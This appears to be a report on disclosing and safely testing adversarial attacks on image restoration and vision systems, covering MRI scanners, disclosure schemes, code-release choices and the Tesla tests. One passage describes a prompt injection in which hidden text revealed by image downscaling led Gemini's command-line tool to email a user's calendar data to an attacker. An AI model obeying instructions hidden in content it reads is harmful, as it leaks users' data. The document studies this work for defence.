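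Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, proposed that disclosures should aim to inform users and their security staff, not mainly vendors. They describe a competition to make image classifiers more robust, in which the winning entry's accuracy on ordinary images fell from 79% to 62% and attacks still worked more than half the time. A vendor might reasonably refuse to ship such a patch, and users would then need to know about the remaining risk.

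For an MRI scanner, the user is the hospital. It can't retrain the network, but it can limit access to the computer that reconstructs the images and keep the raw data so that someone can reconstruct a suspicious scan by another method. A hospital could take these steps long before a new software version arrived, but only if someone had warned it.

Lohn and Hoffman also want disclosures to include working attack code. An ordinary security scan can find a vulnerable program by its version number, but the weaknesses of a model that adapts to each user may differ from copy to copy. They consider attack code less dangerous for machine learning than for other software, because the attacks often fail outside the laboratory. That reason is weaker for medical imaging, where conditions vary less. A hospital would also struggle to test its scanners with the code unless it had the raw data and the manufacturer's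 help. For scanners, sending the code privately to the manufacturer would bring most of the benefit with less risk.

Every model makes mistakes, so people must decide whether a wrong output is a flaw before they report it. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. The vendor states both in a model card, a public document that describes the model's purpose and known limits.

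Under Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, a researcher submits sample inputs and the outputs that contradict the model card. The vendor checks whether the samples support the claim and accepts or rejects the report. A researcher who disagrees can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data from the vendor. After a report is accepted, an automatic system keeps the samples and tests later versions of the model on them, because retraining can bring back an old flaw.

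The retesting would work well for restoration, because a manufacturer could keep a set of attacked k-space data and run it through every new version of its software. The scope statement is more of a problem. One sample statement in the proposal lists small adversarial perturbations as a known vulnerability of an image model and warns against sensitive uses. A careful buyer would then keep the model out of a scanner, but the vendor could also reject a report of such an attack as out of scope, even if a hospital was already using the model. Cattell and colleagues would widen the scope of a general-purpose model when an unplanned use became common, but use by a few hospitals might never count as common.

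They also note that adversarial examples often have low priority, and that simple steps such as JPEG compression can defeat them. Such steps work only against attackers who don't expect them, as CERT/CC's warning about preprocessing implies. The scheme's first planned trial, at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2024, was about generative AI, not image restoration.

### One report for many recipients

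Longpre, Zhu and colleagues write in *FLARE-AI* (2026) that the coordinators CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE, which manages the CVE list, have begun to include AI flaws in their ordinary procedures. They cite a 2024 paper on this work by Allen Householder and colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC. But few of the AI researchers they spoke to knew that these coordinators existed.

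A flaw in one AI system often exists in similar ones, so telling a single company isn't enough. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise a 2025 proposal by 34 authors for a Disclosure Coordination Center. A researcher would send the centre one standard report, including evidence of how often the failure occurs. The centre would pass it to everyone in the supply chain who could help, from data providers and model repositories to developers and government agencies. It would also decide when to tell the public about sensitive flaws. Such a centre could ask every scanner manufacturer to check its software, even if the researcher didn't know which products were affected.

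FLARE-AI, which appeared in June 2026, is an attempt to build part of this. Longpre and colleagues began by comparing 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security organisations and incident databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They identified five problems:

- Researchers often didn't know where to report a flaw or what would happen to the report.
- The systems accepted different kinds of flaw and classified them differently.
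- The forms asked for very different amounts of information, from 7 fields to 53, and often left out details that engineers need.
- Recipients rarely passed reports on, and had no common format for doing so.
- Few systems gave guidance on material that is illegal even to possess, such as sexual images of children.

The problem of illegal material hardly applies to restoration, but the other problems do. Four of the 12 reporting systems accept reports only about their own company's products. The other eight accept reports about any system, and five of those, including CERT/CC's, coordinate with other organisations.

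Researchers using FLARE-AI fill in a single form with six required fields. The software turns the answers into a machine-readable report, which the researcher can keep or send to selected developers, databases and coordinators. If the researcher names a model, the software adds the relevant organisations to the list of recipients.

One option is to report the flaw through VINCE, the platform that CERT/CC uses to coordinate ordinary software flaws. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*, staff from CERT/CC and from a university team for AI security incidents review the report and, if they think it is warranted, arrange for the affected companies to receive it.

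FLARE-AI accepts any type of flaw, so a researcher could use it to report an attack on an MRI network. But Longpre and colleagues designed it for general-purpose AI, such as chatbots, and the recipients they name do not include scanner manufacturers. The most useful part of FLARE-AI for image restoration is therefore probably the route through CERT/CC.

The public version of FLARE-AI is an early demonstration, and its designers haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. They have left for future work the flaws that spread through further training or shared data. BadSR, an attack that poisons a super-resolution model's training data, spreads this way. FLARE-AI also isn't a compliance tool, since it doesn't format reports for particular regulators.

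### Whom to notify in three cases

The proposals mostly use examples from classifiers and language models. The table applies their ideas to three findings about image restoration. The attack on a commercial scanner is hypothetical.

| Recipient | Attack on an open research model | Attack that transfers to a commercial scanner | Tampered model on a public repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model authors | First, shortly before publication | Yes, but without details of the product | The genuine authors, if the file imitates their model |
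| Repository host | Yes, so that it can add a warning | Only if it hosts the open model | First, so that it can remove the file |
| Manufacturer | A short notice, in case its software is similar | First, with the data and code | At once, if its product may contain the file |
| Coordinator | If the researcher lacks contacts | If several manufacturers may be affected, or one doesn't reply | Yes, to help find affected products |
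| Regulator | No | If the flaw could harm patients | If a regulated device contains the file |
| Hospital | No | The test site at once, others when they can act | At once, if it uses the file |

If a researcher successfully attacks an openly released MRI network and has no evidence that any product contains it, sending the network's developers the paper a few weeks before publication should be enough. The developers can correct the documentation, add the attack to their tests or release a retrained version. Removing the network from its repository would mainly inconvenience other researchers, since the file isn't malicious. A long embargo would achieve little, because nobody knows how to make such a network fully robust.

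A manufacturer may have built something similar to the flawed method, and its engineers can run the attack on their own software, which an outsider usually can't do. Only a handful of large companies make MRI scanners, so writing to their security contacts takes little effort. A regulator or hospital can't act on the attack until someone connects it to a product.

If the attack also works on a commercial scanner, ordinary CVD fits well because the manufacturer owns the software, can reproduce the failure and may be able to change the product. A CVE identifier for the affected software version would help hospitals check whether they have it. The report should include the software version, the scan settings, the attacked raw data and the code.

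The disclosure should also state how often the attack works. If it succeeds on 12 of 40 scans, the observed rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 45%. Failing on 20 scans doesn't show that the scanner is safe, because an attack that works 14% of the time would still fail 20 times in a row in about 5% of such tests.

The hospital that hosted the test can limit access to its reconstruction computer immediately. Other hospitals should receive a warning as soon as they can act on it, even if the new software is years away. Health-ISAC, an organisation through which the health sector shares security information, could carry this warning. Spring and colleagues mention it as part of the effort to improve how medical device makers handle vulnerabilities. The manufacturer may have a legal duty to inform the regulator, but a researcher who believes patients are in danger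 shouldn't rely on the manufacturer to do so.

A researcher should act faster when a tampered model is on a public repository, where the host can remove the file the same day. A scan for malicious code won't reveal an attack like AdvSR, which alters only the weights, so the researcher should send the host test pictures on which the altered model fails and a clean version doesn't. Warning the uploader privately is risky because they may be the attacker, and the warning would give them time to hide the evidence or upload the file elsewhere.

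An embargo of several weeks would do more harm than good here. Users can protect themselves if they stop using the file, and more people will download it each day the warning is delayed. The public warning should include the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, so users can recognise exact copies. The hash won't match a copy that someone has trained further. A coordinator can help trace those copies and any products that contain them, though it will probably miss some.

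### Warning people about a known weakness

There is a reasonable case for notifying nobody when a paper only shows that another neural network is fragile. According to Spring and colleagues, researchers published more than 1,900 papers on adversarial examples between 2014 and August 2020. If researchers had sent one letter per paper to every company that used neural networks, each company would have received about five letters a week, most about a problem it couldn't fix.

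People who handle vulnerability reports already have too much to read. At a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July, participants said their workload had risen sharply as AI tools found more bugs in ordinary software. They complained of duplicates, false alarms, and reports about abandoned projects with no clear owner. Generic warnings about image restoration would add to that workload and might delay work on a report about a real scanner.

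Lohn and Hoffman report that the British government doesn't disclose flaws in software that is "vulnerable-by-design", because it sees no security benefit in fixing one flaw in such software. They object that applying this policy to machine learning could leave users unaware of the risks in many systems.

A weakness can be well known to researchers and unknown to the people who depend on the model. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford working paper, says that too many organisations that adopt machine learning are "oblivious to their vulnerabilities". Spring and colleagues saw no clear line of communication between academic researchers and the people who run deployed systems. Participants in the workshop described by Musser and colleagues thought the attention given to AI flaws could discourage companies from looking for them.

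None of this is direct evidence about restoration. A company that sells learned MRI reconstruction employs specialists who probably read the same papers as the attackers. A hospital's security staff, who control access to the scanner, are less likely to read them, and if they searched for guidance they would find a note about classifiers.

A letter is worth sending when it could change what the recipient does, for example by identifying an affected product, a tampered file or a defence they could adopt. For the general weakness, a single public note would serve hospitals better than hundreds of letters. CERT/CC could write a counterpart to its 2020 note, VU#425163, that covers restored images, includes classical methods and lists precautions hospitals can take without a patch. The benefit is hard to predict because there is little evidence that the 2020 note led any company to test or change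 a product.

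## What do authors and conferences do about disclosure in practice?

Papers that attack restoration models rarely discuss disclosure. In a small sample from 2025 and 2026, none has an ethics statement or mentions warning anyone, and only one links to the attack's code. Some papers on classifiers discuss misuse, but their authors often publish working code. Several conferences ask authors to write about possible harm, but a statement doesn't ensure that anyone receives a warning.

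### Four papers on restoration

In the table, "none mentioned" means only that the paper doesn't refer to it. The researchers may still have warned someone privately.

| Paper | Ethics or impact statement | Notice to affected parties | Attack code | Attacked weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buğday and colleagues, MRI | None | None mentioned | Released | Not applicable; the attack changes the input |
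| Duba-Sullivan and colleagues, super-resolution | None | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| *RefSR-Adv*, super-resolution | None | None mentioned | None mentioned | Not applicable; the attack changes the reference image |
| Guo and colleagues, super-resolution | None | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |

This illustrative sample is too small to give a reliable rate. Even if half of all papers on restoration attacks had an ethics statement, four chosen at random would all lack one about 6% of the time (0.5⁴).

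The papers discuss danger mostly as a reason for doing the research. Buğday and colleagues warn that false details could harm patients. They consider a deliberate attacker when they test ways to detect tampering, but don't discuss whether their own code might help one. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues want people to be more careful about where they get models. They also plan to make their altered models harder to detect, and they don't discuss whether publishing that work would be wise.

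The other two papers give defenders slightly more help. *RefSR-Adv* suggests compressing the reference image, ignoring reference features that match the scene suspiciously, or fine-tuning the model on attacked images, but it doesn't test these ideas. Guo and colleagues tested two simple defences against their own backdoor, JPEG compression and storing pixel values less precisely. The backdoor still worked at least 70% of the time on every model when pixel values were stored less precisely. This result could keep defenders from relying on an ineffective precaution, but it also reassures attackers.

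The missing notices have a reasonable explanation, which is that all four papers attack research models, so no company had a product to patch. But notifying the models' developers would have taken little effort. They are mostly other researchers, whose names appear in the reference lists. *RefSR-Adv* attacks four models, and four e-mails could have reached the developers of all of them. A developer might have corrected a mistake in reply, or added a warning to the model's download page.

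### Warning the people responsible

Research on classifiers offers a good precedent. Before submitting their paper, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defences they had broken. They offered to share code or attacked images so the designers could check the results. The designers of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth never replied. The researchers then published the code for every attack.

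This kind of notice gave the people who knew each defence best a chance to find errors in the attack. Its purpose differed from that of a report to a software company because the defences were research proposals, so there was no patch to wait for. Such notice would be just as useful in restoration, where an attack can appear to succeed because someone set up the target model incorrectly.

Attacks on commercial services need more than a courtesy e-mail. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked image classifiers run by Google, Baidu, Tencent and Imagga with a black-box method that uses only the label the service ranks first. With pixel changes of up to about 13 grey levels, one version succeeded 100% of the time against Google and Imagga, 90% against Baidu and 75% against Tencent, using about 20 queries per image on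 average. The best earlier method they tested succeeded against Google 53% of the time.

Their ethics section is much more detailed than anything in the restoration papers. They say they kept the number of queries low, paid any fees the services charged, and considered the interests of the companies, other researchers and the people shown in the test images. They call coordinated disclosure "less applicable" because the weakness is a general property of neural networks, not a bug in one company's software. They still say they are notifying the companies' security teams upon the paper's acceptance.

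Their reason for setting aside coordinated disclosure would be sound for an open research model but is weak for a commercial service. Each service has an owner who could reproduce the attack, look for unusual queries, or warn customers who rely on the labels to block harmful pictures. Liu and colleagues also found that a version of their attack with added noise completely evaded Blacklight, a defence designed to detect series of similar queries. A company that relies on such a defence would want to know this early. If the companies hear about the attack only after the paper is accepted, the conference's reviewers will know about it first.

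An ethics statement may also have no visible effect on what authors release. In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) describe how to generate images that classifiers mislabel. They acknowledge "potential dual-use implications" and state that they didn't attack any real service. They released the code, and their statement includes no conditions on its use. Releasing it this way may well be the right decision for an attack on research classifiers, but the statement doesn't explain how they reached it.

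### The Trail of Bits case

A 2025 case shows how hard it can be to judge a disclosure from the outside. Trail of Bits, a security company, tested products that shrink large pictures before passing them to an AI model. Shrinking can reveal text that a person wouldn't see in the full-size picture, and the model may then follow that text as an instruction. As in an attack on restoration, the model acts on a different image from the one the user saw. But shrinking is a simple fixed calculation, so this isn't an attack on restoration itself.

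Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, a blog post from August 2025, names the affected products, including several ways of using Google's Gemini model, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the AI product Genspark. In the most serious demonstration, a picture caused Gemini's command-line program to send a user's calendar data to an attacker's e-mail address. The program was connected to an outside service whose default settings allowed it to act without asking the user.

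Trail of Bits also released an open-source tool, still in beta, that produces such pictures. The post gives no date on which Trail of Bits told Google or Genspark about the attack, and it reports no reply from either. Outsiders cannot judge whether releasing the tool was reasonable, because the two companies may have had months to prepare or may have learned of the attack from the post.

In the post, Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, showing users the exact picture the model receives, and requiring confirmation before the model takes a sensitive action. People could follow this advice immediately, without the tool. The tool mainly helps a company find out whether its own product is vulnerable, which depends on the method and software it uses to shrink pictures. Releasing the advice first and the tool some weeks later would have kept most of the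 benefit and given slower companies time to act.

Researchers could record in a few lines whom they told, when, what they sent, and how each recipient replied. A lack of replies is also worth recording, since it may justify publishing before a fix exists.

### A survey of language-processing research

No survey of disclosure in image restoration papers exists, but there is one for a neighbouring field, the security of language-processing systems. For *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) examined 80 peer-reviewed papers, 60 from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024. They recorded whether each paper discussed ethics, misuse and coordinated disclosure, and whether its code was public. If they found no mention of disclosure in the likely sections, they searched the full text for words such as "disclose" and "contact".

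They found "alarming gaps" in harm reduction and disclosure, even though conferences in the field had already changed peer review to improve research practices. They compare much of this work to "grey hat" hacking, in which hackers enter other people's systems without permission, hoping to make them safer. Most academics likewise attack companies' models without being invited to, so they rely on their own judgement about what is acceptable.

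Like the table of restoration papers, the survey misses any private warning that the authors didn't write about. It also covers only peer-reviewed papers. Lent and colleagues note that many papers on attacks appear online without peer review, and disclosure practice might be worse in those.

The survey recommends 60 to 90 days' notice, whereas CERT/CC normally plans to publish after 45. If the attack is on a commercial scanner, the manufacturer should be able to reproduce the problem and tell hospitals how to limit access within 90 days, but probably can't retrain a reconstruction model, test it on patients' scans and install it in that time.

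Sometimes researchers have no manufacturer to notify. Lent and colleagues discuss a thought experiment by Kohno and colleagues in which researchers find a flaw in an implanted medical device whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Publishing respects the patients' right to know, but it may frighten people who can do nothing about the flaw. Kohno and colleagues show that different moral theories support different decisions about whether to publish. An old scanner that nobody maintains raises a similar problem, although a hospital can disconnect it from the network more easily than a patient can replace an implant. Researchers in this position can also tell a computer emergency response team or a trusted group of specialists without telling the public.

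### What conferences require

Conferences can influence disclosure because authors need their approval to publish. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has authors complete a checklist. In 2025, it asked them whether the paper discussed the work's harmful effects, and suggested providing defences as well as attacks as one way to reduce harm. It also asked about safeguards for data or models with a high risk of misuse. A paper without the checklist faced rejection before review, but authors could answer "no" to a question if they gave a reason. Reviewers could refer a paper to separate ethics reviewers, and the conference could reject papers on ethical grounds in rare cases.

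ICML, another large machine-learning conference, required an impact statement in 2025 but supplied a stock sentence for authors who saw no consequences they needed to highlight. CVPR, the main computer vision conference, has encouraged authors to discuss possible harm but has not generally required it. A paper that attacks a denoiser could therefore satisfy either conference's policy on statements without mentioning disclosure, unless a reviewer raised the issue.

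USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, has stricter rules. Since 2025 it has required authors to discuss ethics and to share their artifacts or justify withholding them. Its programme committee can reject a paper on ethical grounds. Liu and colleagues based their ethics section on USENIX's guidelines, which probably explains why it is much more detailed than Jiang and colleagues' statement. Conferences revise their rules often, so authors need to check the current call for papers.

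The requirement to share artifacts may conflict with caution about misuse. A researcher who wants to withhold attack code has to persuade the committee that the danger outweighs the loss to other researchers. This is a sensible default, because reviewers can't easily check an attack without the code. But private access would be enough for reviewers, and a conference could let researchers delay the public release while a manufacturer works on a fix.

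Late disclosure can also put reviewers in a difficult position. Lent and colleagues describe another thought experiment by Kohno and colleagues, in which a company's employee reviews an anonymous paper and finds that it reveals a severe flaw in the company's software. Warning the employer would protect its customers but break the confidentiality of peer review. Lent and colleagues point out that the authors could have prevented this dilemma by planning coordinated disclosure from the start. The same conflict could easily arise with MRI reconstruction, since the few companies that make scanners employ many of the people qualified to review such a paper.

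Conferences could reduce this risk by asking anyone who submits an attack paper whether the attack affects an identifiable product and, if so, when they told its maker. For most restoration papers, "no product that we know of" would be an acceptable answer. The question would take a minute to answer, and it would be harder to answer with a stock sentence than a general request to discuss harm would be.

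### What to release

Authors have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing, and these differ in how much they hinder attackers and how much they hinder other researchers.

| Option | Cost to benchmarking | What it denies an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Full code | None | Nothing, though the attacker still needs access to a target |
| Attacked data only | High for comparing models; low for retesting the same model | A ready-made way to attack new images |
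| Access on request | Delays, and no access for people whom the authors don't trust or don't answer | Anonymous downloads |
| Responsible-use licence | Small, unless a company's lawyers object to the terms | Nothing, if the attacker ignores the licence |
| No release | High, because other groups can't tell whether they have reproduced the attack correctly | Some time and effort |

Google researchers Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023) published pictures altered to fool a classifier and the code for testing a classifier on them, but not the code for altering more. *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* presents 22 ways to disguise a picture so that a classifier fails to recognise it but a person still can. The disguises resemble those that people use to get forbidden pictures past Google's filters. Without the code, anyone who wanted to use the disguises elsewhere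 would have to reimplement them. They would also have to tune them further, because the researchers had tuned them to pictures of one size from one data set.

The benchmark was still useful, and Stimberg and colleagues used it to compare more than 30 existing classifiers. But a fixed set of attacks has limits. In their results, classifiers trained on 19 of the disguises became very accurate on those 19 but improved much less on the three held back from training. Without the generating code, other groups can't easily produce new variations to test whether a classifier has learned anything general.

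Releasing only attacked data would work less well for most restoration attacks than for the disguises, which don't depend on the classifier, so one set of pictures can test every model. Experiments by Darestani and colleagues suggest that an adversarial perturbation usually works best on the model for which the attacker computed it. If Buğday and colleagues had released only their attacked k-space data, a manufacturer whose network passed the test would have learned very little. The data would still help someone train a detector or check whether a new version of the same network had improved.

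Giving access on request can work well. Tramèr and colleagues obtained the code for all thirteen defences they audited, because the designers had either published it or supplied it when asked. But access on request depends on authors answering e-mails for years after they have changed jobs. Someone must also decide who should get access, which is easy when a scanner manufacturer writes from a company address and much harder when an unknown student does.

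A licence is the weakest safeguard against deliberate misuse. Liu and colleagues place their code, data and model weights in a public archive and promise a "responsible usage license" as their protection against harm, but their ethics section doesn't give its terms. A criminal willing to tamper with a medical scan won't worry about breaking a licence. A licence might discourage a company from building the attack into a product, and it would remind honest users of the risk. But it shouldn't count as a reason to release something that would otherwise be too dangerous.

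Results are hard to check without released code, even when the paper describes the method in detail. The printed pseudocode for the MRI attack limits the real part of the altered k-space data to values between 0 and 1. That real part is often negative, and replacing every negative value with zero would change the scan far more than the attack's stated bound allows. Buğday and colleagues measured almost no difference between the clean and attacked inputs, so the program they ran probably did something else. Readers can check the released code to find out. If only the pseudocode had been published, another group might have followed it exactly and obtained very different results.

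Small differences cause trouble too. *RefSR-Adv* uses the official code of all four target models but still warns that its baseline scores may differ from those in the original papers. Guo and colleagues list a "perturbation budget" p among their settings, but their equations use other symbols for the limits, so readers have to guess how p applies. If a second group finds that an attack does less damage to its own model, the model may be more robust, or the group may have rebuilt the attack badly. This ambiguity is a serious problem because weak attacks have often misled defenders.

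Altered weights need separate treatment because they can be used in an attack without further work. Anyone could upload a model made with AdvSR to a repository under a new name, without understanding how it works. But defenders need such models to build and test detectors. Reid and colleagues already had the attack, while an outside group would first have to train its own altered models. A reasonable compromise would be to publish altered weights that confuse two harmless categories, such as teapots and vases, and supply the others on request. The harmless weights would probably be almost as useful for testing a detector, although someone would have to check that they leave similar traces in the image.

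For an attack that works only on research models, full release is usually best. Other groups can verify the result and test their own models, and an attacker still has to find a vulnerable product and get access to it. If the attack works on an unpatched commercial scanner, researchers should give the manufacturer the code at once and release it publicly later, on a date set in advance. Without a date, a slow manufacturer could keep the code private indefinitely.

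### Can withholding code still delay an attacker?

Withholding code delays an attacker only if the code is hard to rebuild, and AI coding agents have made rebuilding easier because they can write, run and correct programs with little human help.

In PaperBench, a test OpenAI published in April 2025, AI agents had to reproduce 20 papers from ICML 2024 without seeing the authors' code. The best agent averaged about 21% of the available marks. On a smaller set of papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning reached about 41% after 48 hours of work. Agents have improved greatly since then, so these scores understate what they can do now.

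Even the 2025 score may have understated the risk from attack papers. PaperBench graded the reproduction of a paper's whole set of experiments, but an attacker needs only one attack that works. Many restoration attacks are also short. The pseudocode for the MRI attack has 19 numbered lines, and the pseudocode in *RefSR-Adv* has 15. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues didn't release their code, but they give the formula for their training loss and link to public versions of all three super-resolution models they altered. Guo and colleagues' method is longer and less clearly specified, so reproducing it would take more trial and error.

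An attacker who reimplements a published attack can also easily tell whether it works by checking if the false line appears in the scan. The result doesn't have to match the published figures to the nearest decibel. But a defender who wants to compare two networks fairly needs the original attack with the same settings. Withholding code may therefore obstruct careful defenders more than attackers.

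Withholding code can still delay people without technical training, such as most hospital insiders, who might give up if they had to rebuild the program, even with an agent's help. Some agents may also refuse an openly malicious request, though an attacker could present the same task as a robustness test. Nobody has measured how long any of these restoration attacks takes to rebuild with a current agent. Researchers could do this with little effort by giving an agent each paper without its code, recording the time until the attack first works on a public model, and comparing the rebuilt attack with the original.

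The value of delaying the release of attack code depends on how long the flaw takes to fix, so a short delay is most useful for flaws that someone can fix quickly. Suppose an agent and a moderately skilled user need a week to rebuild an attack. If the manufacturer needs two years to update its scanners, withholding the code protects hospitals for about 1% of that time. If the product is a website that its owner can correct in ten days, the same week covers 70% of the time needed. For ordinary software, Lent and colleagues cite a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7 that attackers exploited more than half of widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure.

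To slow down a competent attacker for longer, researchers would have to withhold the description of the method as well as the program. That would hurt defenders, who can learn more from an account of how researchers found an attack than from a finished script.

However, neither an agent nor its user can work out the details of a particular product from a general description. These details include the name and version of a vulnerable scanner, the weights of its reconstruction network, and how an intruder could reach the raw data. Other researchers rarely need them to test their own models, and an attacker would struggle to find them alone. If a restoration attack works on a real product, these are the most useful details to keep private until the manufacturer and the hospitals have had time to respond.

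## How can deployed medical and vehicle systems be tested safely and lawfully?

The safest test uses an isolated copy of the product, with written permission from its owner and its manufacturer, and exposes no one who hasn't agreed to take part. Testing the product itself matters because attacks on research models can't show how a commercial product would respond. American and European rules require manufacturers to manage security risks. Among the binding ones, only the EU's AI Act names adversarial inputs, and its duties for medical devices don't apply yet. Researchers who test a product without the manufacturer's permission have some legal protection, but it has large gaps.

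### What open models leave unknown

Manufacturers don't publish the networks in their MRI scanners, or most of the processing around them. A scanner's software may combine signals from several receiver coils, correct distortions and filter the finished image. The whole chain produces

P(G(A(z + δ)))

where z and δ are the k-space data and the perturbation, as before, A is the processing before the network, G is the network and P is the processing after it. An attacker who has studied only a network similar to G doesn't know what A will do to the perturbation or what P will do to the false detail.

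Both stages could weaken an attack. Some software compresses the signals from many coils into fewer channels, which removes any part of δ that lies in the discarded combinations. A smoothing filter would dim a false line. If the line is two pixels wide and 200 grey levels too bright, averaging each pixel with its neighbours on either side lowers the peak to about 133. But an edge-sharpening filter would make the line stand out more.

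Rounding is a less reliable defence than it seems. If the software rounds raw values to steps ten times as large as the perturbation, about nine in ten values round to the same result as they would have without the attack, and the rest move by a whole step. The average change is the same as before rounding, but with added noise, and the attack may or may not still work.

To find out whether a commercial scanner is vulnerable, someone has to attack the scanner itself. A successful attack on UNet doesn't prove that the scanner is vulnerable, and if an attack made for UNet fails on the scanner, that is little evidence that the scanner is safe.

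### A test protocol for an MRI scanner

The manufacturer could run the following test alone, but an outside team working with it and a hospital would make the result more credible.

1. The researchers get written permission from the manufacturer and from the hospital that owns the scanner. The agreement names the software version, the computers and the people who may see the results. It sets a publication date and covers data the team collects by accident, such as the staff passwords that the CT-GAN researchers' device picked up.

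2. The manufacturer installs the reconstruction software on a separate computer with no connection to the scanner, the image archive or the hospital network. If the software runs only on the scanner's own computer, the hospital takes the scanner out of use and disconnects it. Before patients return, an engineer reinstalls a verified version and runs the usual quality checks.

3. The team chooses its data. A phantom is an object with known contents that hospitals use to check scanners, so any extra detail in its image must be false. But a phantom looks little like a knee, and a network trained on patients may treat it differently. The team therefore also replays stored raw data from past patients, with ethics approval and without names. Head scans need extra care because software can rebuild a recognisable face from them. There is no patient in the scanner at any point.

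4. Before the first attack, everyone agrees what counts as success and when to stop. Success might mean that two radiologists report an injury that they don't see in the ordinary reconstruction. The test stops if an altered file turns up outside the isolated computer, if the software sends a command to the scanner, or if the hospital needs the machine for a patient.

5. The team reconstructs the clean data, then the same data with random noise, and then the attacked data. The noise has the same size limit as the attack and shows whether ordinary variation would have caused the same error. The team starts with published attacks and adapts them to the product, using the network's gradients if the manufacturer will supply them and repeated queries if not. A search that needed 5,000 reconstructions at 30 seconds each would take about 42 hours, or most of a weekend.

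6. Radiologists read the images on a separate viewing system, without knowing which ones are attacked. Most of the scans should be clean, as they would be in a clinic, and no reader should see two versions of the same scan close together. The team records PSNR too, but the readings decide whether the attack could mislead a doctor.

7. The team reports privately to the manufacturer, including its failed attempts, and they agree when to warn other hospitals, if necessary through a coordinator such as CERT/CC.

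8. After the fix, the team repeats the original attack and designs a new one against the repaired software. If an attack fails on 59 scans from different patients, the team can be 95% confident that it works on fewer than 5% of similar scans. The team also compares clean scans from before and after the fix, in case accidental errors have become more common.

The report should give separate results for attacks that use full knowledge of the software and attacks that use only its output. A hospital deciding how urgently to act needs the output-only results, while an engineer comparing two networks may learn more from the full-knowledge results.

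### Bench rigs, closed roads and the Tesla tests

A team can first test a car's vision system on a bench rig, which is the car's camera computer on a table, fed with recorded video and connected to simulated steering and brakes. If an attack works there, the team can try it on a stationary car, and only then on a closed road, at low speed, with no other traffic and a trained driver who can take over. If the car uses a restoration model, for example to remove rain from the picture, the team records both the restored picture and the car's decision, since either could go wrong without the other.

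Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes an early series of tests on a commercial car. The lab attacked networks that recognise rain and lane markings, so the tests provide little evidence about restoration, but they show how much an attack can change when moved from a computer to the road.

The researchers used a Tesla Model S with software from 2018. They had already broken into its Autopilot computer, so they could replace the pictures before they reached the network that controls the automatic wipers. The network scores each picture from 0 to 1 for how likely the windscreen is to be wet. The researchers had to treat it as a black box, partly because Tesla had compiled some of its layers into a form they couldn't read. Each query took at least a second, which ruled out methods of estimating gradients that need many queries.

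They used particle swarm optimisation instead, starting with 50 random noise patterns. Each round moved every pattern towards a combination of its own best version so far and the best pattern in the swarm. The score of one picture rose from 0.0113 to 0.8204, although the two versions looked almost identical, and the wipers started.

To find an attack that could work on the street, the researchers showed images on a television in front of the car and used the car's response to each one to guide the search. Random black and white dots hardly raised the score, perhaps because the camera couldn't resolve them. Worley noise, a computer-generated texture that can look like stone or water, turned on the wipers.

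The researchers also tried to hide a lane marking from the car. This took patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably have noticed them, and the researchers concluded that the lane recognition was robust in this respect. It was easier to make the car detect a lane that wasn't there. A few small stickers at an intersection led the car, in its automatic steering mode, towards the lane for oncoming traffic. Testing only for missed lanes would have wrongly reassured Tesla.

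It is unclear from the report on the tests whether the road was closed or Tesla had agreed to them. A team repeating the work today should settle both points in writing before testing.

According to The Register (2019), the researchers told Tesla about the flaws before they published. The report includes part of the code that used an ordinary software flaw to break into the Autopilot computer, and notes that a 2018 update had fixed the flaw. But in replies that Tencent Keen Security Lab published, Tesla dismissed the attacks on the networks, saying that the television test was unrealistic and that the stickers were not a real-world concern because a driver can always take over. InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane* quotes Tesla as praising the work but ruling it ineligible for its bug bounty scheme, which pays people who report flaws.

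Tesla's objection about the television was reasonable. Its argument about the driver is weaker because it depends on the driver noticing the error in time, and it doesn't apply to a driverless car. A scanner manufacturer could similarly argue that a radiologist would notice a false detail, but the clinical reading in the MRI protocol would test that claim.

### Consent and representative tests

Physical tests can affect people who never agreed to take part. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2020) examined seven papers about hats, glasses, clothing and printed patches that fool face recognition or hide the wearer from a person detector. None discussed consent procedures or formal approval, and only one discussed possible harm to participants. That study limited the number of volunteers because it involved shining infrared light at people's faces.

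The tests were also small. Two papers each tested their method on one person, the largest test had ten people, and one paper's sample size remained unknown. Many participants were the researchers or their friends and colleagues. Albert and colleagues object to calling such attacks "real world", partly because people may rely on the attacks. Campaigners had already asked several members of the group about using these methods in dangerous situations.

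The review paid particular attention to papers that had attracted press coverage and left out objects such as stop signs, so it isn't a survey of vehicle or medical research. Its criticisms still apply to the protocols above. Radiologists who read attacked scans are research participants, particularly if the team hides the purpose of the test, as the CT-GAN researchers did at first. Other drivers near an open-road test face its risks without having any say in it.

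The choice of scans matters too, because an attack or a fix that works on ten knees from one hospital may fail on patients of a different size or age. Albert and colleagues also note that research on public data sets often escapes ethics review because it seems to involve no human subjects. An ethics board might therefore never review an attack on fastMRI scans, but a hospital should ask its board to approve replaying its own patients' data.

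### Do any rules require adversarial tests?

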